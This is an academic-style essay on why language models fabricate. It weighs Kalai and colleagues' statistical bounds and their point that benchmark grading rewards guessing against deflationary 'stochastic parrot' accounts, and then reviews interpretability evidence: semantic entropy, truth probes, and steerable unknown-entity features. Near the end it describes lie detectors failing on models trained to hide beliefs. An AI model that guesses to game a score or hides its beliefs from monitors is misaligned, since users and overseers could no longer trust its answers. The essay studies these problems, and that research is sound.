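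Suppose that a base model's training text never gives this date, and that the source of the text, when it does mention birthdays, always states them. If we ignore 29 February, there are 365 possible dates, so the question has 364 wrong answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know". With nothing to favour any date, the model gives each a probability of 1/365, or about 0.27%. The threshold is 1/364, which is slightly higher, so the method labels every date as an error, including the right one. The right date makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 1/2. No string is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then

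err ≥ 2 × 1/2 − 2/364 − 0 ≈ 0.995.

The model's actual error rate is 364/365, or about 0.997, so the bound is very close.

A model that always answers "I don't know" escapes the bound. It gives that reply a probability of 1, whereas the source never produces it here, so δ is 1 and the bound falls below zero. The model can avoid errors because it is badly calibrated. But bad calibration doesn't guarantee accuracy. A model that always answered 3 July would also have a δ of 1, and it would be wrong unless that happened to be the right day.

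To estimate how often a model faces questions like this, Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing. If 20% of the items in a large sample have appeared only once, then the next item has a chance of about 20% of being something new. They call the share of training facts that appear exactly once the singleton rate, sr. For arbitrary facts like birthdays, which follow no pattern, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

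err ≥ sr − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where N is the number of training examples and each question has 364 wrong answers. Suppose that the training text contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and that 20 million of them concern people whose birthdays appear only once. Then sr is 0.2, the term with N is about 0.015, and a perfectly calibrated model will be wrong on at least 18% of birthday questions. With only a million statements and the same singleton rate, the guarantee drops to about 8%, because the smaller sample leaves more room for chance.

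The singletons matter because they indicate how many people the text has left out, and models need not get the singletons themselves wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated method that memorizes every birthday it has seen, even once, and guesses only when it has seen none. In the example, its error rate would be at most about 20%.

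The proof that no method can do much better starts from the fact that training can't depend on a birthday that isn't in the training text. We can therefore treat the date as if it were drawn at random after training. As with the year of *Zicherman*, understanding the words wouldn't help. A biographer who had never come across the date would also have a 1 in 365 chance of guessing it.

The theorem explains false details better than invented entities. Models often invent references, though one might expect this to be rare because authors publicize their work and most publications appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2026 paper and suggest that the cause may be a poor model, meaning one that represents the available information badly. A neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

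Their clearest example of a poor model involves counting letters. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as 2 or 3. It processes the word as tokens such as "D", "EEP" and "SEE", which hide the spelling. A related model, DeepSeek-R1, spells the word out letter by letter before answering and gets it right. This explanation is plausible for letters but only a suggestion for references, so the rival account is weakest for cases like *Varghese*.

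### Why guessing pays

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues (2025) argue that it often fails to do so because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday then has an expected score of 1/365, while abstaining scores zero. Guessing therefore does at least as well on average, however unsure the model is. They examined ten popular tests and found that nine used this kind of grading.

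These scores influence which models and methods companies adopt. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini is slightly more accurate than its GPT-5-mini, but o4-mini gets more than three quarters of the questions wrong, while GPT-5-mini often abstains and makes far fewer errors. A company that ranked methods by accuracy would also reject the consistency check, because it reduced the number of right answers as well as wrong ones for all four models.

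As a remedy, the 2026 paper proposes penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the question. If a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses L points and abstaining scores zero, a model should answer only if its chance of being right is above L/(1 + L). For a model that is 60% sure, answering scores an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points when the penalty is 1, but 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6 points when the penalty is 3, so it should abstain in the second case. When the questions stated a penalty of 1, the consistency check raised GPT-5's average score from 0.18 to 0.30 and also raised the other three models' scores.

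The same experiment shows a problem that better grading alone may not solve. When the questions stated penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, all four models without the check scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. Perhaps earlier training had made the models prone to guess, or they were bad at estimating their chances of being right.

The incentive argument is convincing about what a company should expect if it trains and selects models for accuracy alone. Companies also use other measures, so we can't infer from it how much of the fabrication in today's chatbots comes from this. Like the bullshit account, it attributes fabrication to the system's aim, because the usual grading treats a falsehood and an admission of ignorance alike. But it doesn't depend on the claim that the model's words are meaningless.

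### Is fabrication inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucination is inevitable only for base models, and their theorem applies only to base models that are calibrated. A post-trained model can abstain, as their database with a calculator does. In the 2026 paper, they accept that a well-behaved chatbot should therefore be poorly calibrated in their sense.

An earlier proof by Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) that every language model will hallucinate on infinitely many inputs seems to contradict this. It uses diagonalization, a method of constructing something that differs from every item on a list. We list all possible models and all possible inputs, then define a "ground truth" that gives one correct output for each input. For the tenth input, we choose a correct output that none of the first ten models produces, and do the same for every other position. The tenth model is then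 wrong on the tenth input and every later one, and the same pattern holds for every other model.

The two results are compatible because they count errors differently. In the diagonal construction, only one output per input is correct, so a model that answers "I don't know" is usually wrong. Kalai and colleagues count that reply as valid. The diagonal proof also shows only that some ground truth defeats every model, and this ground truth need not resemble the facts people ask about. *Language Without Propositions* accepts the mathematics but points out that models also hallucinate on tasks that don't involve the self-reference used in such proofs.

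Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid hallucinating by giving up calibration. They use an earlier framework by Kalai and Vempala, in which the facts are the statements that the source of the training text can produce. A model "innovates" if it gives some probability to statements that aren't in its training data. A model that hallucinates must innovate, because everything in the training data counts as a fact. Das and Srivastava prove that, in nearly all cases, a model that innovates also hallucinates.

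Let K be the largest possible number of facts and |U| the number of statements that the training data don't contain. If a model innovates at all, it hallucinates with a probability of at least 1 − K/|U|. With at most a million facts and a billion unseen statements, that probability is at least 99.9%. If 30% of the model's output is new, we should expect at least 29.97% of its output to be hallucinated, and more training data won't help unless it makes the model innovate less. In this framework, the only sure way to avoid hallucination is to repeat the training data.

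This result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts. That is reasonable for the possible dates of one person's birthday, but not for arithmetic, where a system that has learned to add can tell that 4,817 + 2,305 is 7,122 and not 7,123, even if neither sum is in the training text. The calculator that Kalai and colleagues describe produces new statements all the time without error. Das and Srivastava also consider a weaker assumption, which lets some unseen statements be more likely to be facts than others, within a limit, but the guarantee weakens as the limit grows.

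They tested the idea on simple models that predict each word from the few words before it, trained on 2,350 customer reviews. Human and AI judges decided whether each generated text could be a review, and any that couldn't be one counted as a hallucination. The rate of hallucination closely followed the rate of innovation. But such models write poorly, and producing a garbled review is quite different from giving a false birthday, so the experiment is weak evidence about chatbots.

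Das and Srivastava emphasize that their framework has no semantic notion of truth, and they interpret hallucination as a result of innovation without semantic feedback. Deflationists might welcome this, but the feedback in question is an evaluation of outputs, which developers then use to retrain or adjust the model. A person or program that marks answers right or wrong can supply it, whether or not the model's words refer to anything.

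### Propositions instead of words

The philosopher Mácha agrees with deflationists that language models are missing something, but argues in *Language Without Propositions* that it is a representation of propositions rather than reference. Propositions are what sentences express and what can be true or false. Even if every word in a model had the right link to the world, the model could still combine the words into a false sentence.

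The argument starts from the claim that a system must represent truth if it is to produce only truths. To represent truth, it must represent propositions, which are the things that are true or false. But a language model represents tokens. For Mácha, a proper representation of a proposition would be a separate unit that has a truth value, that engineers can find and change on its own, and that is tied to a fact or to a reliable record of one.

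Mácha's best evidence comes from attempts to correct facts in trained models. In one case, a model gave the capital of Namibia as "Namibia", and researchers edited it to answer "Windhoek". The edit also made the model less likely to answer "Moscow" when asked for the capital of Russia. If the model had stored each fact separately, correcting one shouldn't have affected the other. Mácha proposes to give each basic proposition its own independent vector, and takes the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein's early theory that the world consists of mutually independent facts. No one has built a large model this way, and Mácha presents it as a research programme.

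The Namibia case shows that the model's facts were entangled, but not that it had no representation of them. Mácha even allows that current models represent such propositions in a distributed form. Whether they also represent truth is partly an empirical question about what goes on inside them.

Mácha's proposal also has to account for the cases that the missing-reference argument couldn't explain. The database with a calculator avoids falsehoods by looking things up and abstaining, and it would be a stretch to say that its "I don't know" depends on a representation of truth. Confabulating patients have beliefs, so they presumably represent propositions, but they still say false things. Mácha answers that people make mistakes within a system of beliefs that they can justify, whereas a model produces all its output by the same statistical process. This distinguishes people from models, but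 the explanation then depends on justification rather than on propositions.

Mácha doesn't claim that representing propositions would be enough, and treats the lack of a reliable source of truths as a separate problem. That problem matters in the birthday example, where a model could represent all 365 propositions about the date of Kalai's birth, each in its own vector, and still have no evidence about which one is true.

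## Which error patterns does the account predict?

If missing reference causes fabrication, language models should make some kinds of error and not others. Deflationists may not accept this, because two of the people who coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" have recently explained it in ways that leave little to test.

### A description or a hypothesis?

Bender (2026), in *Stochastic Parrots*, a blog post written five years after the paper, calls the phrase one attempt "to make vivid" what language models do when people use them to produce text. On this reading, the phrase describes how a model works, as "pump" describes a heart, and implies nothing about when the model will be wrong. Mitchell (2026), in *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot*, instead uses the phrase to name a mistake people make when they conclude that a model is intelligent because they associate fluent language with intelligence.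 Pointing out this mistake doesn't imply a prediction about errors either, because fluency alone would be poor evidence of intelligence even if a model answered every question correctly.

Others have treated the phrase "stochastic parrot" as a hypothesis. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) describes tests of GPT-3's decision-making, information search, deliberation and causal reasoning, and suggests that in some instances GPT-3 "is not just a stochastic parrot". Bender objects to the word "just" in such discussions because it implies a scale, perhaps of functionality, on which the model ranks low.

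Salvaggio (2026) calls the analogy "increasingly contested". One reason is that people use it to make several different claims. Some are about mechanism, such as the claim that a model only records how often one word follows another. This was true of older programs that counted short sequences of words, but a transformer computes a new representation of each token from its context. Others are about performance, such as the claim that a model's apparent skill will collapse on unfamiliar material. Still others are about status, such as the claim that only someone who can answer to other people for what they say is really using language, which would exclude a model however well it performs.

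Evidence can count against the claims about mechanism and performance, but error rates are irrelevant to a claim about status. A critic whose prediction fails can therefore defend the claim about status instead, perhaps without noticing that it is a different claim.

The missing-reference argument depends on a claim about performance, because its conclusion is that models make things up, and deflationists have made such claims. Bender and Koller wrote that a system trained only on form "would fail a sufficiently sensitive test" because it can't connect its utterances to the world. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think the word "bullshit" predicts chatbots' behavior better than rival words do. Even Bender's 2026 encyclopedia article uses the language of testing, offering an "alternative hypothesis" to the claim that models reason. Under this hypothesis, they only model the distribution of word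 forms, and the people testing them interpret the output as reasoning.

The qualification "sufficiently sensitive" makes Bender and Koller's claim hard to refute, because whenever a model passes a test, a defender can reply that the test wasn't sensitive enough. Bender and Koller partly prepare this reply when they allow that memorized responses might earn high scores "in evaluations where perfection is not expected anyway". But they also name particular tasks, and we can check how models have done on those.

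### The predictions on record

One of these tasks was to help A fend off a bear. *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (2024), a paper about teaching the debate, takes the argument to be that complicated queries would necessarily expose the octopus's shallow understanding. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recasts the story as a test, arguing that the octopus can answer convincingly about the catapult or the bear only if it accurately understands A's situation.

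GPT-2 did badly on this test. One reply recommended placing the sticks over your head, after which "Your heart will stop and you will not feel fear." Bender and Koller thought it gave such replies because it didn't know what the prompt meant. Current chatbots give practical advice. If giving such advice requires understanding the situation, current chatbots understand it.

A deflationist can reply that Bender and Koller's argument covers only systems trained only to predict text, and that chatbots have also had post-training. This is a fair reply, but it means the argument doesn't apply to chatbots when they invent court cases, just as it doesn't apply when they give good advice.

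Arithmetic is a clearer failed prediction, because base models have succeeded at it too. Bender and Koller treated arithmetic as a small external world that language has to be mapped onto, so they thought completing "Three plus five equals" was beyond any pure language model. *Truthful AI* (2021) made a better prediction. It classed wrong sums as failures of language modelling, since a good imitation of human text would get them right, and expected larger models and more computing power to correct them. This happened, and current systems work on research mathematics.

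Bender and Koller accept that unit tests would give a learner partial grounding. Like a unit test, a written sum such as "3 + 5 = 8" pairs an input with an output, so they could reply that a model learns to add from grounded material rather than from pure form.

This reply has two problems. Developers didn't have to equip base models to recognize sums, although Bender and Koller thought they would have to for unit tests. More importantly, web pages are full of sums, tables, quizzes and answer keys. If these count as grounding, then real models have never trained on form alone, and the first premise of the missing-reference argument is false. A deflationist can't treat the same training text as grounded when explaining a model's successes and ungrounded when explaining its fabrications without saying which parts ground what.

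Bender and Koller also said that fully accurate translation by a system trained without translated examples would seem to contradict their view. General-purpose models now translate well between major languages, but they aren't a clean test because their web training text includes many documents together with their translations.

In 2020 they could reply that accurate translation might not require understanding, but Bender's 2026 article makes that reply harder. It uses the sentence "The police denied the protestors a permit because they feared violence" and a second version with "advocated" instead of "feared". A French translator needs a feminine singular pronoun if "they" means the police, and a plural one if it means the protestors. According to the article, patterns in text can approximate the right choice, but the general case requires understanding the text and knowing about the social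 world. This claim is riskier than the 2020 one because a model that reliably chose the right pronoun in new sentences would count as evidence of understanding, unless a defender can call every success an approximation.

### Two readings of "by chance"

None of those tasks is about fabrication, but Bender later discussed it. *Tech experts are starting to doubt that ChatGPT and A.I. ‘hallucinations’ will...*, an Associated Press story (O'Brien, 2023), quotes Bender as saying that language models "only ever make things up", so when we deem their output correct, "that is by chance". Bender added that developers might tune models to be right more often, but the remaining failures would then probably be in more obscure cases, where readers find them harder to notice.

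Language models can do better than random guessing. A random guess at an open question about a name or a place is almost never right, but Gemini 3 Pro answered 71% of the questions correctly in the SimpleQA experiment by Kalai and colleagues. So "by chance" is false if it means "no better than random guessing". Bender can't mean this, because a system that developers can tune to be right more often isn't guessing at random. Bender's encyclopedia article mentions a "random-chance baseline" only to argue that claims about a model's capabilities need a theory of how it beats that baseline.

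"By chance" could instead mean that the answer is true but the system doesn't produce true answers reliably. For example, someone who looks at a stopped clock at the right moment learns the correct time by luck. On this reading, a model could be right quite often and still be right by chance each time, if it could easily have given a false answer.

We can check for this kind of luck by asking the question again to see whether the answer changes, and by considering whether the answer would have been different if the facts had been different. Asked for the capital of France, a model names Paris nearly every time. If France had moved its capital to Lyon a century ago, people would have written about Lyon as the capital, and a model trained on their text would probably name Lyon. A correct guess at Adam Kalai's birthday does badly on both checks, because the next run would probably give another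 date and the guess would have been just as likely if he had been born in a different month.

Each model in the SimpleQA experiment answered every question twice, which gives a rough idea of how stable right answers are. About 86% of Gemini 3 Pro's right answers came up again, compared with about a third of its wrong ones. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were about 92% and 67%. Most right answers to these questions therefore weren't lucky in the sense that another run would have gone differently, though wrong answers can be stable too.

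On this second reading, whether a model is right by chance depends on the question. Chance is a good explanation for a correct answer about an obscure person's birthday, but a poor one when the question is the capital of France. This supports a practical warning about obscure questions, but not the general claim that all of a model's correct answers are correct by chance.

### Five predictions

Which errors the deflationary account predicts depends on which systems it covers. In *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!*, Kempt and Lavie (2026) accept that the parrot metaphor can explain confabulation, since a system that guesses what an appropriate answer looks like isn't bound by the facts. They think the metaphor may fit models that have only been pretrained, but argue that it has lost its relevance for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering and can find and correct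 mistakes in them. They still expect reasoning models to be brittle, because these models lack grounding and common sense.

A deflationist could restrict the account to base models, but then it would not explain ChatGPT's inventions. Bender applies it to current chatbots, so the predictions in the table apply to them too. The statistical rival is Kalai and colleagues' explanation that models fabricate because they are trained to fit the distribution of text and evaluated on tests that reward guessing.

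| Prediction | Premise behind it | Who is committed to it | Does the statistical rival predict it? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nothing inside a model separates true output from false, beyond how well the words fit | No model of the world lies behind the text | Hicks, Humphries and Slater; Bender and colleagues | No, it allows such a difference where the training data support one | An internal state that tracks truth or recall when the wording is equally likely |
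| 2. Errors have the shape of the genuine article | The system produces words that fit the preceding text | Shah and Bender; Bender | Yes | Many errors that are badly formed, such as citations in no known format |
| 3. Accuracy follows frequency in text, and models treat names of nonexistent things like real names | Only patterns in text guide the output | Anyone who thinks models only manipulate form | Yes for arbitrary facts, but it allows models to learn to abstain on unfamiliar names | Accuracy where frequent wording and the facts disagree, or a different response to made-up names |
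| 4. More text does not end fabrication | No amount of form supplies the missing link | Bender and Koller, if missing meaning causes fabrication; Bender, as quoted by O'Brien | Yes for calibrated base models, but it expects abstention to help | A useful text-only system that almost never fabricates |
| 5. Perception or action reduces fabrication, while more text at hand does not | The missing link to the world is the cause | Anyone who defends the missing-reference argument | No, it expects help from whatever supplies the answer | Documents that help more than images, or images that don't help at all |

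The deflationary account predicts that nothing inside a model separates true output from false except how well the words fit the context. A model gives a well-known answer such as "Paris" a much higher probability than any one guess at an obscure birthday. Deflationists can accept this difference because text that states common truths is likely text.

Hicks, Humphries and Slater come close to this in the Scientific American article, where they find little reason to think that a model's outputs are connected to any internal representation. *A Primer on Large Language Models and their Limitations* (2024) argues more bluntly that nobody can meaningfully separate one output from another because "there is no algorithm for truth". This argument conflates recognizing truth with distinguishing recall from invention. People have no algorithm for truth either, but they can often tell whether they are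 remembering a name or making one up. A model might likewise contain a signal that distinguishes a case it encountered in training from one it is putting together, even if it has no general way to recognize true statements.

Finding such a signal wouldn't settle the matter, because a deflationist could say that it tracks only how familiar the text is, which is a fact about form. Researchers could test this with familiar falsehoods, such as the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, and obscure truths, such as those found in old court records. A state that separated the true statements from the false ones would be hard to explain as a record of familiarity. This result would be a smaller problem for Bender and Koller than for Hicks and colleagues, because Bender and Koller allow that models learn "some reflection of meaning".

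The bullshit account can be tested in a related way. *Machine Bullshit* reports that reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that uses people's ratings, is associated with greater indifference to truth on its Bullshit Index. If indifference varies with training, token prediction alone doesn't explain it, because every model the account covers predicts tokens.

The prediction that errors will look plausible is almost certainly true, but it does little to support the missing-reference argument. The *Primer* reports that three versions of ChatGPT, when asked for the standard academic references on a technical topic, produced references that looked plausible but were untrue. The rival statistical account predicts the same, because it describes a model that has learned what plausible text looks like without having the facts. Patients with Korsakoff's syndrome also mostly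 confabulate plausible things, even though their words refer.

A narrower and more useful prediction is that if a model doesn't know what its words stand for, some of its errors should be well formed but absurd to anyone who does. GPT-2's advice about sticks and ChatGPT's claim that 2.5 billion people live on Mars are errors of this kind. The invented case *Varghese* is different, because a lawyer who knew what a court is could have made it up. If the missing-reference argument is right, absurd errors should persist as text-only models improve. If the rival statistical account is right, they should become rare, because so much text covers what sticks do and where people live, while mistakes about birthdays and obscure citations should last longer.

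Predictions about frequency start from Bender and Koller's remark that the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. Their example is four-legged dogs. Writers seldom mention that a dog has four legs, because readers assume it, but they do mention when a dog has three. Researchers call this mismatch reporting bias, and *The World of an Octopus* (2021) examines how it influences a language model's perception of colour. A system that followed the most frequent wording would make errors wherever people write mainly about exceptions.

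The rival account also ties errors to frequency, because a model has to guess any fact that its training text never states. So a finding that models are more accurate about famous people than obscure ones would favour neither account. Cases of reporting bias, where people rarely state a fact because it is obvious, are more informative. A good model of text could infer that dogs usually have four legs from everything else people write about dogs, even if they rarely state it. If models get such cases right, their accuracy doesn't depend only on how often people state the fact. This would still be learning from text, but it would weaken the claim that only superficial fit guides the output.

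Testing the claim that models treat names of nonexistent things like names of real ones also requires comparing a made-up legal case with an equally obscure real one. A made-up case name has never appeared in the training text, so a model that describes a famous case and declines to describe the made-up one may only be responding to unfamiliarity. A lawyer without access to a database couldn't tell the obscure case from the made-up one either, so we shouldn't expect a model to. But if the model declined to describe both, that would still count against the prediction, because it would mean that the model doesn't automatically write about any well-formed name as if it knew the thing.

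Bender and Koller say explicitly that more form, here more text, doesn't help a system learn meaning. In the Associated Press story, Bender says fabrication "isn't fixable". The same story includes the opposite forecast from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in June 2023 that the hallucination problem would be much better in a year and a half or two years, and that by then "we won't still talk about these". Judges and researchers are still talking about hallucinations in 2026, so Bender's forecast has held up better.

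The forecast that fabrication would not end was also safer, because a single invented citation in a million answers would confirm it. To learn anything from this prediction, we need to know how fast the rate of fabrication falls as models train on more text, and on which kinds of question.

We also need to leave out errors that models copy from people, because these aren't confabulations. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test with 817 questions, found that larger models were less truthful. But many of the false answers repeated popular misconceptions, so the result gives Bender less support than it might seem to. *Truthful AI* explains that more training on text wouldn't remove such errors, because language modelling trains a system to imitate what people would write, including their mistakes.

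The two accounts agree that more pretraining won't be enough, but disagree about whether a developer can solve the problem without adding a link to the world. Kalai and colleagues think grading models better and training them to abstain could greatly reduce fabrication. Bender's claim that the problem can't be fixed would be false if a text-only chatbot answered most of the questions people ask and hardly ever fabricated. A chatbot that avoided errors by declining every question wouldn't count.

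The last prediction best distinguishes the accounts. If fabrication comes from a missing link to the world, then giving the system a camera or a robot arm should reduce it, but giving it documents shouldn't, because they are only more linguistic form. Bender and Koller say that a system could learn some meaning from text together with photos or other data about the world, and Bender's comparison of retrieval to papier-mâché suggests that documents leave the underlying problem unsolved. Hicks, Humphries and Slater share the doubts about documents, but they blame the system's aim, so they have no particular reason to expect cameras to help.

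On the rival statistical account, new material helps only if it contains the answer. Court records should help with questions about court cases, and photographs should help with questions about what things look like, but photographs of Adam Kalai would not help a model give his birthday.

Training a model on photographs can test whether reference or evidence prevents fabrication, provided the questions are about things in the photographs and the answers aren't visible. If the photographs also supplied the answers, a drop in fabrication would fit both explanations. Suppose one model is trained on text and thousands of photographs of the Eiffel Tower, and another on the same text without the photographs. If reference prevents fabrication, the first model should be less likely to invent a date for the tower's completion. If evidence does, the photographs should have no effect on the date given,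 but an encyclopedia page should make fabrication much less likely.

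## Does anything inside a model separate recall from invention?

On the deflationary account, a model's true and false outputs should differ internally only in how well the words fit. Researchers have looked for other differences by comparing a model's repeated answers, training classifiers on the numbers inside the network, and finding internal features they can switch on and off.

### Comparing repeated answers

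Early researchers checked whether a model's probabilities matched how often it was right. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found a poor match in T5, BART and GPT-2. Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had more success with larger models. They showed a model several of its own answers to a question and asked for the probability that a particular one was correct. Accuracy improved when they kept only the questions where that probability was above 0.5. The larger models were also well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, though less so when "none of the above" replaced one of the options.

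Farquhar and colleagues developed semantic entropy, a measure that doesn't require the model to assess itself. A program samples ten answers to the same question. A language model sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. The program then calculates the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group. A high value suggests a confabulation. The entropy is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing, about 1.03 if they split into groups of five, three and two, and about 2.30 if they all mean different things.

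When asked repeatedly which country has fado as its national music, Llama 2 named Portugal every time, but it gave a different function for the protein STARD10 in each answer. A method that flags such variation can raise false alarms. It flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service because some answers gave the full date and others only the year.

Researchers usually score such detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen right one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy calculated from the exact wording and 0.70 for asking the model whether its answer was true. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (Brzezinka, 2026) retested semantic entropy on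 four newer models, including Gemma-4-12B and Qwen3-14B, and got scores between 0.76 and 0.81.

Deflationists can accept all of this, since they already expect a model to spread its probability more widely on some questions than on others. Semantic entropy, like Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, misses errors that a model repeats. Confidence may be especially unreliable for detecting invented court cases. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) reports that an entropy signal useful elsewhere pointed the wrong way on questions about citations.

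### Training a classifier on the network

Researchers look inside the network by training a small classifier called a probe. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) test this method in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They ran statements labelled true or false through Meta's model LLaMA 30b and recorded the vector that a late layer computed for the last word of each statement. They then trained the probe to predict the label from this vector alone, and tested it on statements about a subject it hadn't encountered.

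The probes classified 69–97% of the statements correctly, depending on the subject. For scientific facts, accuracy was 81–83%. But when Levinstein and Herrmann negated these statements, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", accuracy fell to 37–41%, worse than guessing. Adding negated statements about companies to the training set raised it to only 53–60%. The probes had apparently detected something that accompanies truth in simple affirmative sentences.

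They also tried a method that needs no labels. It trains a probe to give a sentence and its negation probabilities that add up to one, as a coherent set of beliefs would. These probes were right only 50% to 57% of the time, mostly because they had learned to detect which sentence contained the negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann's main objection would apply even to a probe that handled negation. Researchers can only label statements whose truth is fairly clear, and such statements tend to share other properties. A successful probe might therefore detect whether a sentence is "true and commonly believed", or true and written in the style of Wikipedia, rather than truth alone. Requiring the probe's probabilities to be coherent doesn't help, because the probabilities that a sentence is and isn't "true and commonly believed" also add up to one.

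This objection gives deflationists a good reply to any successful truth probe, since the probe may be detecting agreement among texts. Levinstein and Herrmann aren't deflationists, however. They reject Bender and colleagues' inference that a system trained to predict text can't use a model of the world, arguing that tracking truth might help it predict text. They think whether such a system does track truth is largely an empirical question.

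Later work has made much progress on the negation problem. A method by Bürger and colleagues separates two directions in a model's internal space, one that tracks truth whether or not a sentence contains a negation and one that reverses when it does. *Social Priors* (2026) applied this method to Qwen3-32B, and the general truth direction scored an AUROC of 1.0 on both affirmative and negated statements. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that early layers mainly encode whether a sentence is negated. A stable truth direction appears in later layers for simple facts, but less clearly for arithmetic.

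Some evidence also suggests that truth probes don't just detect beliefs that people have held. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people in a past era believed. It used a second probe to separate these from statements that were false even by that era's beliefs, and this probe's direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's. The truth probe might still detect what most people write now, and the paper acknowledges that it may track coherence or likelihood.

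A detector can also succeed without revealing much about the model that wrote the text. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detected unsupported statements in document-based answers by training probes on the internal states of a different model as it read the answers. This doesn't show that the internal states of the model that wrote the answers also distinguished supported statements from unsupported ones.

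A better test uses a probe to read the model's state before it has written anything. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, did this with 784 questions and three small models. The paper compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, its subject and any year it mentioned. Among questions that the model didn't answer correctly, the probe of Gemma 2 2B was 16.3 percentage points better than the best question-only classifier at predicting whether the model would decline or confabulate. The margin was 7.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and only 2.2 points for Llama 3.2 3B, which could be noise.

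Predicting whether an answer would be correct was harder. On Qwen3, the probe was at most about 3 points better than a question-only classifier, which was within the noise. A probe's high accuracy can therefore reflect which questions are hard more than the model's internal state. On Llama, the probe's advantage was 21 to 25 points on two other sets of questions. Kazei notes that Llama 3's developers had trained it to decline questions that it tended to answer confidently and wrongly.

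Probes for lying have a similar problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested detectors on 31 models told to lie, and the detectors worked better on more capable models. But detectors based on internal states or output probabilities did much worse on 13 models trained to hide a belief that Cooney had confirmed from their written reasoning. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

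### Switching features on and off

A network may contain information it doesn't use, so researchers test for use by changing the internal state and checking whether the output changes. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, did this with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each internal vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. They switched a feature on by adding its direction to the vector while the model ran.

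Researchers asked Google's Gemma 2 models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model gave at least two correct facts about the person or thing it referred to, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then looked for features that were active on only one of these groups in all four categories. They found one that responded to "Michael Jordan" and the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another that responded to "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

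These features affected the answers. When Ferrando and colleagues switched on the unknown-name feature in the 2-billion-parameter chat model, it declined to answer almost all of 100 questions about unknown things, as well as a question about a famous basketball player. When they altered the network so that it could no longer use this feature, it refused much less often. The model normally declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but it invented an answer when they switched on the known-name feature. The effects were weaker in a larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B.

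The dictionary came from the base model, but the experiments changed the chat model's behaviour. Pretraining on text had therefore already produced a signal for unfamiliar names, and post-training seems to have connected that signal to refusals.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a similar mechanism in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a conversation, it replied that it could find no definitive record of him. In conversations, a group of "can't answer" features is active by default. Features that respond to familiar names suppress this group, so the model can answer that Michael Jordan plays basketball. When the researchers switched on the features for known answers in the Batkin conversation, the model named a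 seemingly random sport, such as chess.

The mechanism can misfire when a name is familiar but the fact isn't. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he didn't write. Several known-name features were weakly active. When Lindsey and colleagues turned them down far enough, the model declined to answer. Without any intervention, it had also declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a less famous researcher and one of their co-authors.

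This looks a lot like Hirstein's account of human confabulation, in which a gap in memory leads to a false answer only if a separate check fails. But the evidence is limited. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The changes had to be large, and switching on the unknown-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan.

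Brzezinka got a clearer result with a newer model, Gemma-4-12B, using questions about Polish athletes. The model normally declined 24% of questions about well-known athletes and 73% of questions about obscure or invented ones. Pushing its internal state towards "unfamiliar" made it decline every question about the well-known athletes. Pushing it the other way made it decline none of the questions about obscure or invented ones, and it produced fluent invented biographies instead. Random pushes of the same size garbled the output but didn't produce refusals.

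A model can carry a signal that separates real names from invented ones without acting on it. Brzezinka also trained probes on models' internal states to separate 1,200 real Polish people and cities from 240 invented ones. For the largest model in each of four families, the probes scored between 0.86 and 0.93. Part of this could come from the spelling of the names, since a classifier that used only their letters scored 0.79. Three of the four models still never declined a question in 1,600 answers each.

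Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, suggest why an internal signal may not stop a model from answering. They tested ten models on three sets of questions, some of them unanswerable. Just before each model produced its first word, they compared its scores for the most likely opening of an answer and the most likely opening of a refusal. The difference separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but it still favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable ones. The parts of the network that promote answering act in earlier layers, while those that promote abstaining act later and are often too weak to reverse the result.

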